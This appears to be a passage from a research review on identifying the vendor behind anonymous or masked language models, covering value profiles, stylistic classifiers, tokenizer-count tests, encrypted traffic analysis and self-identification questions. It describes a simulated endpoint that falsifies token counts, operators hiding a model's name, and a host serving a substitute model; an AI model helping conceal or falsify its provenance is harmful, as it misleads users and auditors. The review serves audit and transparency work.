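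Scores also varied about as much between models from the same organisation as between the organisations' averages. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored 1.34 on false balance, while Meta's average was 1.67 and OpenAI's was 1.32. An investigator who matched this model to the nearest company average would have named OpenAI. Much of Meta's poor average came from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of models affected other averages too, since Google's came mostly from its smaller Flash models while Anthropic's included a flagship.

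Together, these two studies are good evidence that vendors differ on average. They don't show that a value profile can identify an unknown model's vendor. Bosnjakovic calls an organisation's signature a "prior", meaning a starting guess that can't replace testing the model itself.

### Picking story elements from a list

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated models' choices from their writing style. They were studying how authorship labels sway AI judges and needed material that carried no model's wording. They gave ten models a list of 200 prewritten sentences, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style, and asked them to pick the 20 most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times, and none wrote a story.

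The researchers guessed which model had made each selection by comparing it with the other 299 and checking which models had made the five most similar ones. The guesses were right 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Using the one, three or seven most similar selections instead gave about the same result.

| Model | Overlap among its own selections | Selections correctly identified (of 30) | Share of guesses naming this model that were right |
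|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.405 | 30 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.247 | 30 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.218 | 25 | 71% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.221 | 20 | 53% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.235 | 20 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.190 | 8 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.136 | 7 | 54% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.153 | 5 | 33% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.120 | 4 | 31% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.072 | 3 | 100% |

The overlap is the number of sentences two selections share, divided by the number of different sentences across both. Two selections by GPT-5.5 typically shared 11 or 12 of their 20 sentences, while two by Mistral Large 3 typically shared fewer than three. Random picking would give two.

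The more consistent models were generally easier to identify, but the average of 50.7% does not distinguish between missing a model and naming it wrongly. The method identified every selection by GPT-5.5, but it also attributed 37 of other models' selections to GPT-5.5, so its "GPT-5.5" verdicts were wrong more often than right. It named Mistral Large 3 only three times and was right each time.

An investigator could probably do better by combining several selections known to come from the same model, since each guess here used only one. A likelihood score might also work better than comparing neighbours, as it outperformed a distance measure in Parikh's data. Chae and colleagues tried neither, since they only wanted to show that the selections differed by model.

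So choices alone can identify models well above chance, and some models very often. The experiment can't show whether choices identify a vendor across releases, because the ten models came from nine developers and only Qwen appeared twice.

### Medical decisions

Models make some decisions much more consistently than they select stories. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave twelve models 50 medical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them. Each dilemma had two defensible recommendations, and every model answered it ten times. The models wrote their advice freely, but another language model then extracted only the option each answer recommended, which removed the writing style.

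Eleven of the twelve models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the dilemmas. When the researchers retested three models on the original wording, only 3% of the decisions changed. Even heavy rewording of the ethically important sentences changed fewer than 9%, while reversing the ethical content changed 23%. The models evidently responded more to the content of a case than to its phrasing.

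A repeatable decision identifies a model only if other models decide differently. Chandak and colleagues examined this by estimating how much weight each model gave to four principles of medical ethics:

- autonomy, or respect for the patient's wishes
- beneficence, or acting in the patient's interest
- nonmaleficence, or avoiding harm
- justice, or balancing individual and public goods fairly

Physicians had reviewed labels showing which principles each option promoted or violated. The researchers found the weights for these principles that best explained a model's choices, then rescaled them to add up to 100%.

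The models' priorities differed about as widely as those of 25 American doctors who took the same test. GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro gave autonomy a weight of 6.1% to 12.8%, compared with 43.7% for the doctors as a group. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large came closest to the doctors.

The 50 decisions would identify a model better than the four weights, because very different sets of decisions can lead to similar weights. If two models disagree on a dilemma and each gives its usual answer 97% of the time, a single answer favours the right model by about 32 to 1. Chandak and colleagues didn't try to identify models, so we don't know how strong the evidence from all 50 decisions would be, but anyone could test this with the raw responses they released.

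### Can another model recognise the vendor?

The methods so far rely on counting. Another method is to show a language model an answer and ask who wrote it. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* with nine models from five families: GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. The guessing model saw one answer and either named a family or declined. The answers covered mathematics, code, summaries, conversation, politics and moral situations.

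For the moral situations, the guesser was told to ignore writing style and consider which values an answer put first, how strictly it treated duties and how it weighed individual rights against collective welfare. But the guesser still saw the full text, including its style, so the results can't show how much the moral reasoning alone revealed about the vendor.

Models recognised one another rather poorly. Random guessing among the five families would be right 20% of the time. Across the tasks, guessers were right 33.8% of the time on average when the other model was released before their training data ended, and 14.9% when it was released later. Claude was easier to recognise from its preferences than the other families were, whereas GPT models were easier to recognise from their reasoning and language.

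Choi and colleagues also report that models are best at recognising their own family, but much of this may come from a habit of guessing their own family. Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of a family's answers that the guesser identifies with the share of its guesses for that family that are correct. In one check, GPT models scored 0.34 on answers from GPT models and no more than 0.02 on any other family. Guessing "GPT" every time would score about 0.36 on GPT answers, assuming equal numbers of answers from all nine models. The Claude models seemed to distinguish some families, scoring 0.42 on Claude, 0.41 on GPT and 0.26 on Mistral, but they scored zero on DeepSeek.

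These low scores are weak evidence of how well a statistical method could identify the vendor from the same moral judgements. The guessers saw one answer at a time and had no reference profiles, so they could rely only on what they had learned about other models in training.

### When the test changes

A model's apparent values depend partly on how researchers measure them. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested 35 configurations of language models on 5,144 situations. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses, and wrote their own. The researchers used the results from each format to build a profile of ten basic values, based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory.

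Seventeen configurations gave enough usable answers to compare their value rankings across ratings, choices and free answers. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers, where 1 would mean the same order. For example, GLM-4.7 ranked stimulation and benevolence highest in ratings, self-direction and benevolence in choices, and security and achievement in free answers. A standard values questionnaire had almost no correlation with the free answers (0.04).

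The order of the options changed the choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test it. The option in position A was chosen between 39% and 66% of the time, depending on the configuration, compared with the 50% expected if order had no effect.

Results also varied by scoring method. Chetvergov and colleagues ran five automated methods on the same free-form answers. One found no values in almost half of the answers, while another found several values in 96%. Four of the methods were compared with the fifth as a reference, and they picked the same top value as it did for between 31% and 82% of answers.

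The medical study had a similar problem. When other doctors relabelled which principles each option served, only six of the twelve models kept the same top priority, even though none of their decisions had changed, and only two kept the same order for all four principles.

These results are a good reason to doubt that a model has one set of values that any reasonable test would reveal. They matter less for identification, because a fingerprint doesn't have to measure values correctly. It only has to give similar results each time the same test is run on the same model, and different results for other models. Even a bias towards position A can help, because with enough questions it is easy to distinguish a model that picks A 66% of the time from one that picks it 39% of the time.

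Chetvergov and colleagues took only one answer to each prompt, so they didn't test whether results repeat in this way. The medical decisions repeated very well. The story selections repeated well for GPT-5.5 but barely at all for Mistral Large 3, so an investigator can't assume that every model has a usable fingerprint on every test.

The defence also works only if the investigator can run the same test, with the same questions, answer format and option order, and the same scorer if the models wrote free answers. Even a small mismatch can weaken the defence, as Yan and colleagues found with batched questions.

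Outsiders can easily repeat a public multiple-choice test, but a production audit based on real conversations is much harder to repeat because they don't have the users' messages and may not know how the auditor labelled the values. They would have to compare value profiles from different tests. The correlations in STONIC suggest that part of a profile would remain after a change from ratings to choices, but little after a change from a questionnaire to free text. Anyone trying to match a published value table to vendors faces the same difficulty.

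### From one release to the next

Repeating a test can identify a model that someone has already profiled. Identifying the vendor of a new model requires that models from the same vendor resemble each other, and Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found signs that they do. Kirgis asked 21 models from six vendors to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). In one scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The vendor comparison used only these ratings, so writing style could not affect it.

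Kirgis then placed each model on a two-dimensional map that preserved as much of the variation in the ratings as possible. Models from the same vendor tended to be close together. OpenAI's models from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.5 formed the clearest group, which stood apart mainly because they judged disloyalty less harshly. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest OpenAI model in the study, was not in the group.

This is the most direct evidence here that values can identify a vendor across releases, since each vendor had at least two models and some had several generations. It is still weak, because visible clusters don't show how often a model would be correctly matched to its vendor, and Kirgis calls the results preliminary. The scoring also differed between vendors, which may have added to the apparent distance between them. Kirgis used the probabilities that the model assigned to its top answers for xAI's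 models and most of OpenAI's, but averaged ten separate answers for the others.

A vendor's models also change over time. Kirgis found that larger and more capable models were further from the average ratings of Americans. Bosnjakovic compared older and newer models across one major version change each at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The newer model showed less of the fault in 26 of 30 comparisons, so a reference profile from an old model would tend to overstate the fault in its successor. Smaller updates, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, showed no such trend.

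Models from some vendors are more alike than models from others. On four dimensions that Bosnjakovic reports in detail, three Claude models from three generations differed by at most 0.05 to 0.22 points, depending on the dimension, while three Llama models differed by 0.51 to 1.19. A new Claude model might therefore be easier to trace to its vendor than a new Llama model, at least on this test.

Claude models looked less uniform in live use. Huang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet shared eight of their ten most common values, but Claude 3 Opus expressed academic, emotional and ethical values more often. Opus also strongly resisted users' values in 9.5% of conversations, compared with 3.0% and 2.1% for the two Sonnet models. Differences between users may explain some of this, because people talking to Opus expressed their own values more often.

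A direct test would be to remove one release at a time and guess its vendor from the remaining models, much as Bruckner did with colours, random numbers and other simple choices. Kirgis and Bosnjakovic each had enough models to run such a test on values, but neither reports doing so.

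## What gives a vendor away in ordinary use?

Most of the methods described so far rely on questions the investigator chose. In a production audit, the conversations may instead come from real users asking about things like late parcels and broken laptops. These conversations can still contain clues to the vendor, and a live service provides other evidence too. Platforms publish a model's specifications and report how many tokens (the pieces into which a model splits text) each message used. The encrypted traffic between user and service has recognisable patterns. Anyone with access can also ask the model who made it.

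Few people can see all of this. Someone who reads published transcripts has only the text, while a customer who queries the model's endpoint usually also gets the token counts. A network operator may see only encrypted traffic.

### The text of ordinary answers

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested how well an assistant can be identified from a single ordinary answer. They sent the same prompts to five companies' assistants (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 answers from each. A neural network trained on 10,000 answers per assistant correctly identified the source of the remaining answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

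Models from the same vendor were harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5 the accuracy was 59.8%, where chance would be 25%.

The investigator doesn't need to know what the users asked. Sun and colleagues trained another classifier on four open models' answers to mostly artificial dialogues. It correctly identified the model for 92.4% of their answers to real users' messages, compared with 96.3% of new answers to the artificial dialogues. A house style doesn't hide the model much either. Accuracy fell only to 91.4% when the researchers told the same four models to write in plain text, and to 93.0% when they set a limit of 100 words.

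Sun and colleagues tested which features distinguished the five assistants by altering their answers in various ways and training a new classifier on each altered set.

| What the classifier saw | Correct assistant (chance: 20%) |
|---|---|
| Full answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1% |
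| Paraphrased answers | 91.4% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

Shuffling the words lowered accuracy by only a few points, so word choice evidently matters a great deal. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "such as", for example, while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". But the models also differ in what they include, since accuracy stayed above 91% after another language model paraphrased or translated the answers, replacing most of the original wording. The paraphrase and translation results assume that the investigator can rewrite the reference answers in the same way, because the classifier was trained on rewritten text.

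Like any closed-set method, the classifier can only name models it was trained on. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, it attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Training on another model's output can also transfer that model's style. After the researchers trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

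### Talking to a live assistant

A real product usually has a system prompt, and its users exchange several messages with it. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, studied conversations of this kind. They had a small language model play one side of 70 everyday situations, such as booking a hotel room or haggling over a used phone. Six models played the other side, each under 40 system prompts that mostly set a tone, such as "concise" or "cheerful".

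A fairly simple classifier identified the model 98% of the time from a few turns, using word and character frequencies, punctuation and length. It even distinguished OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from the larger gpt-oss-120b with 95% accuracy.

The result is weaker evidence for vendor identification than it looks, because four of the six models came from OpenAI and the other two from Meta and Alibaba. White and colleagues also describe the test as ordinary cross-validation, which suggests that the classifier was trained on the same system prompts and topics it was tested on. A business's own instructions would be new to it. LLMmap did work with new system prompts, but it used specially written queries.

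White and colleagues then studied the public customer-service assistants of five airlines. A scripted customer held 50 conversations with each assistant, and each conversation had eight customer messages and eight replies. The researchers replaced every airline's name with "the airline". In a stricter version, they also replaced destinations, airport codes, flight prefixes, countries and currencies, and removed the first turn.

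The airlines don't disclose which models they use, so White and colleagues couldn't have checked a guess about the vendor. They instead tested linkage, or whether two masked conversations came from the same airline's assistant. They used a neural network trained to compare pairs of the artificial conversations, and its training included no conversations from the airlines' assistants.

The measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random matching pair scores higher than a random non-matching pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. In the strictest version, the AUC was 0.867 from one pair of conversations and 0.927 from 50 combined.

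An AUC of 0.867 still allows many mistakes. At the reported cut-off, the network found about 62% of the matching pairs and, judging by the other reported figures, wrongly linked about 10% of the non-matching ones. A third of the test pairs were true matches, but in a log that mixed twenty equally common assistants, only about 5% would be. At the same error rates, roughly three in four of the network's links in that log would be wrong.

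The network may also have linked conversations by details unrelated to the model, such as an airline's baggage rules or refund procedure, which remain after names and places are masked. In another part of the study, White and colleagues used conversations with suspected scammers and got an AUC of 0.96, which fell to 0.81 when they removed messages that both conversations in a pair shared.

System prompts also leave traces. When White and colleagues gave the same model two different system prompts, the network could tell the resulting conversations apart with an AUC of 0.768 from one pair and 0.943 from 50 pairs. Two airlines' assistants could therefore look different even if both use the same vendor's model.

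The airline results show that removing names may not stop someone from sorting anonymous transcripts by product and pooling the evidence about each one, though they don't show that masked conversations reveal the vendor. An investigator could also chat with the public assistants and look for the one that best matches a transcript. This might identify the airline and, if the airline had announced its supplier, the vendor too.

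### The specifications of an anonymous release

Vendors sometimes release a model anonymously to collect feedback before the official launch. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) lists 20 such releases from nine vendors in 2025 and 2026. These releases are a useful test of anonymity because anyone can query the model, and the vendor often confirms later that it made it.

On 20 August 2026, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter without a vendor's name. Two days later, *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the provider kept every prompt, so users had a practical reason to want to know who it was.

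Xi investigated Ox Alpha with a four-stage protocol, numbered 0 to 3. Stage 0 recovers the model's specifications at launch from archived copies of the platform's pages, because specifications change. Ox Alpha had a context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) of 1,048,576 tokens, but the finished product had one of 1,310,720. Someone who compared only the later figure could have ruled out the right model.

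Stage 1 compares those specifications with the platform's whole catalogue. OpenRouter listed 422 models on 23 August, and 48 of them had the same context window as Ox Alpha. Six of those 48 also had the same limit on answer length, and three of the six had the same reasoning settings. The three were apparently Ox Alpha itself, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and a "latest" listing for GLM.

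Xi adds that comparing input types narrowed the list to a single model, but that model was probably Ox Alpha itself. He notes that the combination of image and video input was unique in the catalogue and that the public GLM model did not list video. The useful result is the match with GLM-5.3 on the other settings.

### Counting tokens

Stage 2 tests for a shared tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Models in the same family often share one, while other companies' tokenizers usually split the same text differently. An outsider can't see the tokenizer, but the endpoint reports how many tokens each prompt used.

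That count includes any hidden text that the service places before the user's message. If $s_E$ is the hidden text at endpoint $E$, $u$ is the user's message and $T$ counts tokens, the reported number is

$$n_E(u) = T(s_E) + T(u).$$

If two endpoints use the same tokenizer, subtracting one's token count from the other's for the same message cancels $T(u)$ and leaves $T(s_1) - T(s_2)$, the difference in length between their hidden texts. This difference should be the same for every message. This assumes that each hidden text doesn't change, that its ending doesn't affect how the message is split into tokens, and that the platform reports the counts honestly.

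Ox Alpha's counts were always 75 higher than those of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. After the launch, Xi compared his stored counts with those of the named product, GLM-5.3-Flash, and found the same difference.

| Message | Tokens, Ox Alpha | Tokens, GLM-5.3-Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short identity question, Chinese | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Short identity question, English | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Long text, Chinese | 198 | 123 | 75 |
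| Long text, English | 197 | 122 | 75 |

A constant difference doesn't prove that two tokenizers are the same, because different tokenizers can happen to split a short sentence into the same number of pieces. Three unrelated models passed or nearly passed the test when Xi used only short prompts, but they failed on a fuller set of 20 that included long texts.

| Compared with Ox Alpha | Difference on short prompts | Difference on the full set |
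|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 75 | 75 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| Hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 5 |

Step 3.7 Flash produced the same number as the GLM models, so an investigator who tried only a few short questions could easily have named the wrong company. Xi therefore requires the difference to be identical on every prompt, including at least one long text in each language. He discards a prompt only if the anonymous endpoint gives inconsistent counts for it. This happened once in a separate run, when Ox Alpha reported 105 tokens and then 20 for the same prompt.

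GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 both gave 75, so the test could not show which was closer to Ox Alpha, and Xi relied on the catalogue for that. Models from different companies can also share a tokenizer, since a business that builds on another vendor's open model will normally keep that model's tokenizer.

### Behaviour, and the official answer

Stage 3 checks the candidates against the model's behaviour. Ox Alpha's reasoning controls and its handling of images and video fitted the GLM family. Its answers to questions about recent events were less helpful, because they suggested an older knowledge cutoff. Another group of investigators had used such questions to conclude that Ox Alpha was built on the earlier GLM-5.

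Ben Davis, an independent researcher, had published similar findings on 21 August, the day after the release. 李's *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude* reports that Davis found the constant difference of 75 tokens over 25 prompts. He also sent four test videos to Ox Alpha and to GLM-5V-Turbo, an existing Z.ai model, and the two models' token counts were identical for each video. Both refused audio, whereas MiMo v2.5, a leading rival candidate, accepted it. Ox Alpha used about 1.3 emojis per thousand characters, close to the GLM and Qwen models, while Claude, GPT-5.6 and Grok used almost none. Davis said he was "99% certain" that Ox Alpha belonged to the GLM-5 series.

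Z.ai confirmed on 26 August that Ox Alpha was a preview of GLM-5.3-Flash, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Confirms Ox Alpha as Its GLM-5.3-Flash Model* (2026). Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* added that Chinese-made chips had handled all requests during the test period. Xi's analysis of 23 August had pointed to the right vendor and to the GLM-5.3 line, but had not predicted the Flash variant, which has a new architecture.

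This is good evidence that ordinary metadata can identify an anonymous model's vendor, but as Xi acknowledges, it is only one case. He did not publish his prediction before the reveal, so the evidence for when he made it is his own dated files. His test was also not blind to the rumours, since Davis had named the GLM family two days earlier. That could have influenced which candidates he checked first, though it couldn't have made the token counts match.

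Xi also looked back at ten earlier anonymous releases whose makers had since become known. The specifications listed at the anonymous launch matched the official ones exactly in seven cases, differed by less than 1% in two and matched partly in one. Quasar Alpha, for example, was listed with a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, and the finished model, GPT-4.1, had 1,047,576. No listing pointed to the wrong vendor. This shows that anonymous listings tend to be truthful, but it doesn't give a success rate for identification, because most of these listings had partly disclosed the maker.

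The protocol also lets the investigator decline to name a vendor. Xi did so for a model called Aurora because its 128K context window was too common to mean much. Big Pickle, a model that had been anonymous for over eight months, had a 200K context window consistent with GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. But Xi couldn't run the tokenizer test on it because he had no usable token counts from its platform. Withholding token counts can evidently block this test, at least for some investigators.

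A dishonest service could falsify the token counts instead. Xi simulated an endpoint that claimed to serve GLM-5.3 but passed the questions to a Kimi model and reported the counts GLM would have given. The false claim passed the tokenizer test. Xi caught the deception in Stage 3, because the Kimi model gave its name when he asked. If the operator had also instructed the model to hide its name, Xi would have needed other behavioural evidence.

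### When metadata works better than answers

Xi argues that metadata is more useful than a model's answers for identifying new anonymous releases. To support this, he sent LLMmap's eight queries to GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash three times each. Replies to the same query varied in 14 of the 16 model-query pairs, and neither refusals nor format distinguished the two models.

A model can still be identified when its replies vary. Yan and colleagues' choice test identified GLM-5.3 97.6% of the time with ten questions and GLM-5.3-Flash 99.7% of the time. But the test used reference profiles of both models, and nobody outside Z.ai could have labelled such a profile while Ox Alpha was anonymous.

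The token test avoided this difficulty because an older model with the same tokenizer was enough. Metadata is therefore especially useful for identifying the vendor of a new model, which is otherwise hard. But the test requires token counts for known texts, so readers of an audit couldn't run it on a model that only the auditor can access unless the auditor published those counts.

### Patterns in encrypted traffic

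A network operator can record the size, direction and timing of every packet of data in an encrypted conversation, even though it can't read the text. Most chat services send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. The model's speed affects the time between pieces, and its wording and tokenizer affect their sizes, so the traffic may differ between models even for the same question.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can be identified from its encrypted traffic. They sent each of ten open models 60 prompts, 100 times each, and recorded the traffic of all 60,000 exchanges. A classifier given only packet sizes, directions and timings identified the model with a balanced accuracy of 97.7%, compared with 10% by chance. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct guesses for each model,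 averaged over the models.

Bursts, meaning unbroken runs of packets in one direction, were the most useful information. In a version of the test with one exchange per model and prompt, burst measurements alone gave 94.2% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for all 168 measurements together. The total volume and direction of the traffic gave only 30.2%, because the length of an answer depends heavily on the question. Accuracy fell only moderately with more candidates, from 98.5% with five models to 92.2% with twenty.

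After the classifier had learned the normal patterns, Pouryousef and colleagues added instructions before and after each request. Separately, they changed the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original prompts and settings | 93.2% |
| Reworded prompts | 69.5% |
| Temperature 0.3 | 75.0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 88.8% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 80.0% |

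Rewording the prompts lowered accuracy the most, but the classifier still identified the right model more than two-thirds of the time. The effect of temperature is hard to predict, since 0.3 lowered accuracy much more than 0.5 did. An observer who expected such changes could collect reference traffic under many settings, which would probably recover some of the lost accuracy.

These figures don't show how well the method would identify commercial vendors. The researchers ran all the models on their own equipment, and the main ten were small models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. Several were modified versions of the same Qwen or Llama models. The classifier distinguished Qwen3-14B-Base from a version with extra scientific training almost perfectly, so it was evidently recognising individual models, not only their shared origin.

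Commercial vendors use different hardware and software to deliver their answers, which could make their traffic easier to tell apart. But changing demand and long network routes could blur the patterns. The study does not establish whether either effect occurs.

The method would also often be unnecessary, because the network address usually reveals the vendor when a user connects directly to the vendor's own service. Traffic patterns matter more when a business or marketplace passes the request on and the observer sees only the connection to that intermediary. Readers of a published audit have no packets to analyse, so the method mainly threatens confidentiality while the audit is running.

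### Asking the model who made it

Asking the model seems to be the easiest method. Yan and colleagues asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each through their endpoints, then sorted the 250 answers by hand.

| Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model | 20 | 8.0% |
| The right generation or series | 32 | 12.8% |
| Only the right vendor or family | 109 | 43.6% |
| The wrong model from the right vendor | 26 | 10.4% |
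| A model from another vendor | 63 | 25.2% |

The answers in every row but the last identify the correct vendor, and together they make up 74.8% of the total. That is much better than the 8% that identify the exact model, but the method is still poor, because about a quarter of its answers give the wrong company.

Asking a model repeatedly what it is often doesn't help, because a model that gets it wrong tends to repeat its mistake. Claude Sonnet 5 said it was GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash said it was "gpt-4o-mini", each in all ten answers. Repeating the question could therefore make an investigator more confident in the wrong vendor. Only Gemini 3.7 Flash and MiniMax M3 gave their exact names, and they did so every time.

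A larger survey asked 190 models short identity questions in eight languages, with no system prompt. About 60% gave a name that didn't match their own at least once, but the typical model did this in fewer than 1% of its answers. The overall rate was about 8%. This isn't directly comparable with the error rate from Yan and colleagues, because the survey used different models and questions and excluded endpoints that add hidden text. Both studies suggest that most models usually name the right company, while a minority are wrong very often.

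Errors were rarest when the question was in English and most common when it was in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.8 gave other models' names only when asked in Chinese. Leading questions are also risky, because some models agreed when asked whether they were Qwen or Claude.

A model can't inspect its own weights to find out who made it. It gives a name that its training or system prompt makes likely, which may be wrong. The training text includes many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT or Claude, and some companies may also train their models on a competitor's output. When Kimi K2 misidentified itself, it nearly always said it was Claude. This might be a result of training on Claude's output, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic made the model.

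An investigator with reference profiles can still treat a model's answer about its identity like its answer to any other test question. The answer "GPT-5" would count partly as evidence for Claude Sonnet 5, because that model's profile includes it. But a business can change this answer with a single line in the system prompt, for example by telling the model to call itself Ava. It is less likely to notice and change the model's preference for one cheese over another.

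Vendors who want anonymity can stop a model from naming them. Xi reports that people tried about 300 times to make Ox Alpha reveal its identity and never got a credible reply. After GLM-5.3-Flash launched, he asked it the same questions on OpenRouter and on Z.ai's own service, and it said it was Z.ai's GLM. Whoever ran the Ox Alpha preview had apparently configured it to withhold the name.

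## When does identification point to the wrong vendor, or to none?

An investigator can match a model's behaviour correctly and still name the wrong company. The vendor may have built the model on another company's weights, or the endpoint may serve a different model from the one advertised. Hidden instructions, changed settings and updates can also make a model answer less like its own profile and more like another model's.

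### Models built on other companies' work

Writer's Palmyra X5 behaves so much like Alibaba's Qwen3 235B that identification could point to the wrong vendor. On Parikh's 96 one-word questions, each model was the other's closest match, and Qwen3 235B beat the next candidate for Palmyra X5 by 2.3 nats per question. Bruckner found the same resemblance with random numbers, colours and other simple choices. The distance between the two models' answers was 0.141, about the same as between two halves of one model's own answers. Writer hasn't named a base model for Palmyra X5, although its report on the successor, Palmyra x6, names Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as that model's base.

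Palmyra and Qwen do answer alike. Each is the other's closest match, the distance between them is very small, and two different sets of questions give the same result. A closest match alone would mean little, because every model on a list has one. The similarity doesn't prove that Writer started from Qwen's weights or show which model influenced the other. Writer could have trained Palmyra on Qwen's outputs, or both companies could have used similar data. Hidden text in the prompt may also contribute, since OpenRouter billed Parikh for 243 input tokens when he sent Palmyra a one-line question that came to 12 tokens with GPT-4o.

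The two models aren't identical, though. Parikh counted Palmyra as its own family, and his method always picked the right family when it used all 96 questions. An investigator who had profiled Palmyra could therefore have traced it to Writer, while one who hadn't would probably have named Alibaba.

Nvidia built some of its Nemotron models on Qwen weights, some on Meta's Llama weights and some on its own. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) checked whether these origins were still visible. For each Nemotron, they found the 100 models with the most similar behaviour in a catalogue of 1,159 and counted how many were Qwen models. They then did much the same with the models' weights, using the 15 nearest models in a catalogue of 184.

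| Nemotron models built on | Qwen share of nearest models, by behaviour | Qwen share of nearest models, by weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 28.1% | 20.9% |
| Nvidia's own weights | 20.4% | 11.9% |
| Llama weights | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 14.9% | 12.0% |

The starting weights evidently left a trace that survived Nvidia's training. But these results are averages, which wouldn't identify the origin of a single model. Even for the Nemotrons built on Qwen, most of the nearest models were not Qwen, and at least one of these Nemotrons had no Qwen model among its 100 nearest by behaviour. The behavioural method also needs the scores that a model gives to every possible next token, which readers of an audit rarely have.

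The models with Nvidia's own weights behaved somewhat more like Qwen than the average model in the catalogue did, although their weights were no closer to Qwen's. Nvidia has documented using Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain this. Chang and colleagues could not rule out that the behaviour and weight results differ because the two comparisons used different methods and catalogues.

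Further training can also hide a model's origin. Bruckner found that one Llama-based Nemotron, Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B v1.5, answered more like Qwen models than like any Llama model. Chang and colleagues' study included the same model, but there Qwen models made up at most 18% of the nearest models for any Llama-based Nemotron. A model's apparent origin can therefore depend on the test, so an investigator should try a second kind of test before naming a company.

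Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, offered models several software tools that did the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and recorded which one each model chose. The test included three Hermes models, made by applying the same extra training to two Llama models and a Mistral model. Each Hermes model's choices were closer to those of its own base model than to those of the other Hermes models. The R1-Distill models, which were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, showed the opposite pattern and resembled one another whatever their base. Behaviour can therefore point to the company that supplied the weights or to the one that supplied the training examples, and the investigator may not know which.

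### Endpoints that did not match their names

In Parikh's audit of OpenRouter, 92 of the 96 endpoints best matched their claimed model. The claimed model typically led the runner-up by 1.6 nats per question, though the smallest lead was 0.12. The other four endpoints matched a different model better.

| Claimed model | Best match | Rank of the claimed model | Claimed model's deficit (nats per question) | Extra input tokens billed |
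|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91st | 7.0 | 3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5th | 2.4 | 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2nd | 0.9 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4th | 0.25 | 79 |

The last column compares the number of tokens each endpoint bills for a message with the number other hosts of the same model usually bill for it. A higher count can mean that the host added hidden text, formats messages differently or runs a model with another tokenizer, so it doesn't prove a substitution. Of the 19 endpoints with higher counts, 15 still matched the claimed model.

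Parikh repeated all the questions four days later, once without a system prompt and once with his own. None of the four endpoints matched its claimed model in either run, but the explanations seem to differ.

The endpoint listed as Llama 4 Maverick is the one clear case of substitution. The bills for three further messages showed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens. Gemma 4 31B has exactly these counts at its other hosts, while Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. When Parikh asked the model for its name and maker, it called itself Gemma 4 in two of three answers. The host replied that the endpoint served Meta's official release of Maverick, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts from its own records, and five days later the endpoint was no longer listed.

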